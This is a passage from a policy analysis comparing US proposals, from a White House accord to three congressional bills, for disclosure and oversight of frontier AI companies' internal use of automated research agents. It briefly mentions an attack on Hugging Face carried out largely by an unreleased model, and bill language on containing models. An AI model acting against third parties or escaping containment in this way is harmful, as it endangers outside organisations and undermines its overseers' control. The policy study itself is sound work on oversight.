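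Other evidence could narrow the disagreement. If researchers kept finding new kinds of work that agents couldn't do, people would probably remain central to the research. Measuring how much data models need to learn an unfamiliar task would also help. If they need little, skill at AI research could soon carry over to other fields. If they need a lot of data or slow trial and error, governments would have some time between automation inside the companies and large effects outside. Fist and colleagues include this measure of data needs in their voluntary list, while ARI's filings concentrate on compute and human review.

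### OpenAI's case for public tracking

OpenAI has called for compulsory public tracking that would cover research progress. Fist and colleagues would leave reporting on that progress voluntary, and ARI would keep it largely confidential.

OpenAI's broader policy plan is more favorable to the companies. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and override state laws, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Gaps in those laws, such as the lack of a duty to report a theft of model weights when nobody is injured, could then apply nationwide, and states could no longer close them. ARI would let states demand more than the federal minimum. OpenAI seems to have recognized some of the gaps, since by August it was asking California to strengthen its law.

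The June plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed method for this, and even OpenAI's two reports on its own agents used different grading methods. If each developer chose its own method, nobody could compare the results. CAISI could set a common method, but it would need the companies' data to develop one, and each company would have a reason to prefer a measure that made it look good.

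### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

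Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the auditors are due a month before the common standards, they may at first have to judge each company by its own rules.

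The accord mainly concerns risk management. Auditors might also examine what agents are allowed to do or the company's incident records, but outsiders learn nothing from an audit unless someone publishes the findings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is implementing the accord. Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National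 Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only if companies collaborate with the government and others. ARI would give private examiners a much smaller role, letting them check companies under government supervision but not write or interpret the standards.

The task force has one committee for reporting and response and another, led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, for enforcement, according to 杨's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*. The task force first met on 16 October and has a term of 120 days. If the term began that day, it will end on 13 February 2027, two weeks after the minimum standards are due, so someone else will have to check whether the companies follow them. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's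 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

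The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, included three duties covering internal use. A developer would have to describe in its public framework how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. It would have to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use.

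This is close to what California and New York already require, and a company could probably comply with an equally vague summary. Outsiders would not learn from any of the three duties how much research AI agents did or how much of it people reviewed. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language to the bill on containing models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, Transformer reports.

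Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would give companies that want to sell their models a strong reason to hand over evidence to the regulator. But the approval would come after the company's staff had started using the model. On its own, the approval rule would also not cover models that the company never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

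The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. With good enough access, they could gather all four kinds of information, but the restrictions on OpenAI's first outside assessors show that what evaluators can learn depends heavily on the terms of their access. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would need reliable data on research progress.

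Most of the draft's measures would begin 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon of the best models would increase 32-fold in those 18 months. A duty to file existing records could begin much sooner than a full inspection system, so Congress could sensibly give it an earlier start date.

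Some narrower proposals also deal with disclosure. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report on any internal model that has shown it can greatly accelerate AI research "when unprompted". That condition could exclude most research agents, because researchers tell them what to do. A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated research.

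The table compares what the main schemes would reach. For the three bills, it covers only the provisions described here.

| Scheme | Research progress | Internal activity | Risk management | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Partly, with tests of released models public | Yes, mostly in confidence | Yes, much of it public | Yes, to the regulator |
| Institute for Progress | Public but voluntary | Public but voluntary | Public, by law | To the government, by law |
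| OpenAI's position | Public, by law | Depends on the measures | As in the state laws | As in the state laws |
| White House accord | Little or nothing | Only if auditors look | Yes, to auditors and boards | Only if auditors look |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | Public framework, confidential summaries | Yes, within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Only if the regulator asks | Before release | Only if the regulator asks |
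| SAFE AI Act draft | If evaluators get access | If evaluators get access | If evaluators get access | If evaluators get access |

### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Quarterly filings would probably cost the companies little, because ARI's scheme covers only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training, and they already track their compute. The government would need to spend more than it does now. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, which is less than any developer under ARI's scheme spends on training. ARI's plan might need more, because it would set up permanent supervision modelled on the Federal Reserve's oversight of the largest banks. If the government didn't hire enough people, the filings could pile up unread. To guard against waste, ARI would have the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

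Confidential filings would also give the public little information. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests, publish summaries in only one category, and have the government issue an annual report that combines the companies' data. Averages can hide the company that matters most. If five equally sized companies used an average of 50% of their research compute for autonomous work, all five might be at 50%, or one might be at 90% and the others at 40%.

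The government's recent record strengthens this objection. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

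Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure and would send only particularly sensitive information to the government alone. ARI could move closer to this by requiring its public summaries, which already cover oversight, to include each company's human review rate. This would expose few trade secrets.

Officials could also misuse what they learn, for example by delaying a model from a company they disliked or passing the company's plans to a rival. In June 2026 the US government caused two of America's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). ARI complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

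ARI responds by proposing clear rules for the government's power. Only certain senior officials could order a company to stop, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

These limits on emergency orders don't cover the data. The blueprint doesn't specify which other agencies could see the filings or what they could use them for. Congress could restrict their use to AI safety and require a record of every official who opened them. The government could still interfere without the data, as it did in June when it forced two models offline without any quarterly filings. With better evidence, well-meaning officials could act more narrowly, and a court could more easily tell when an order had no good basis.
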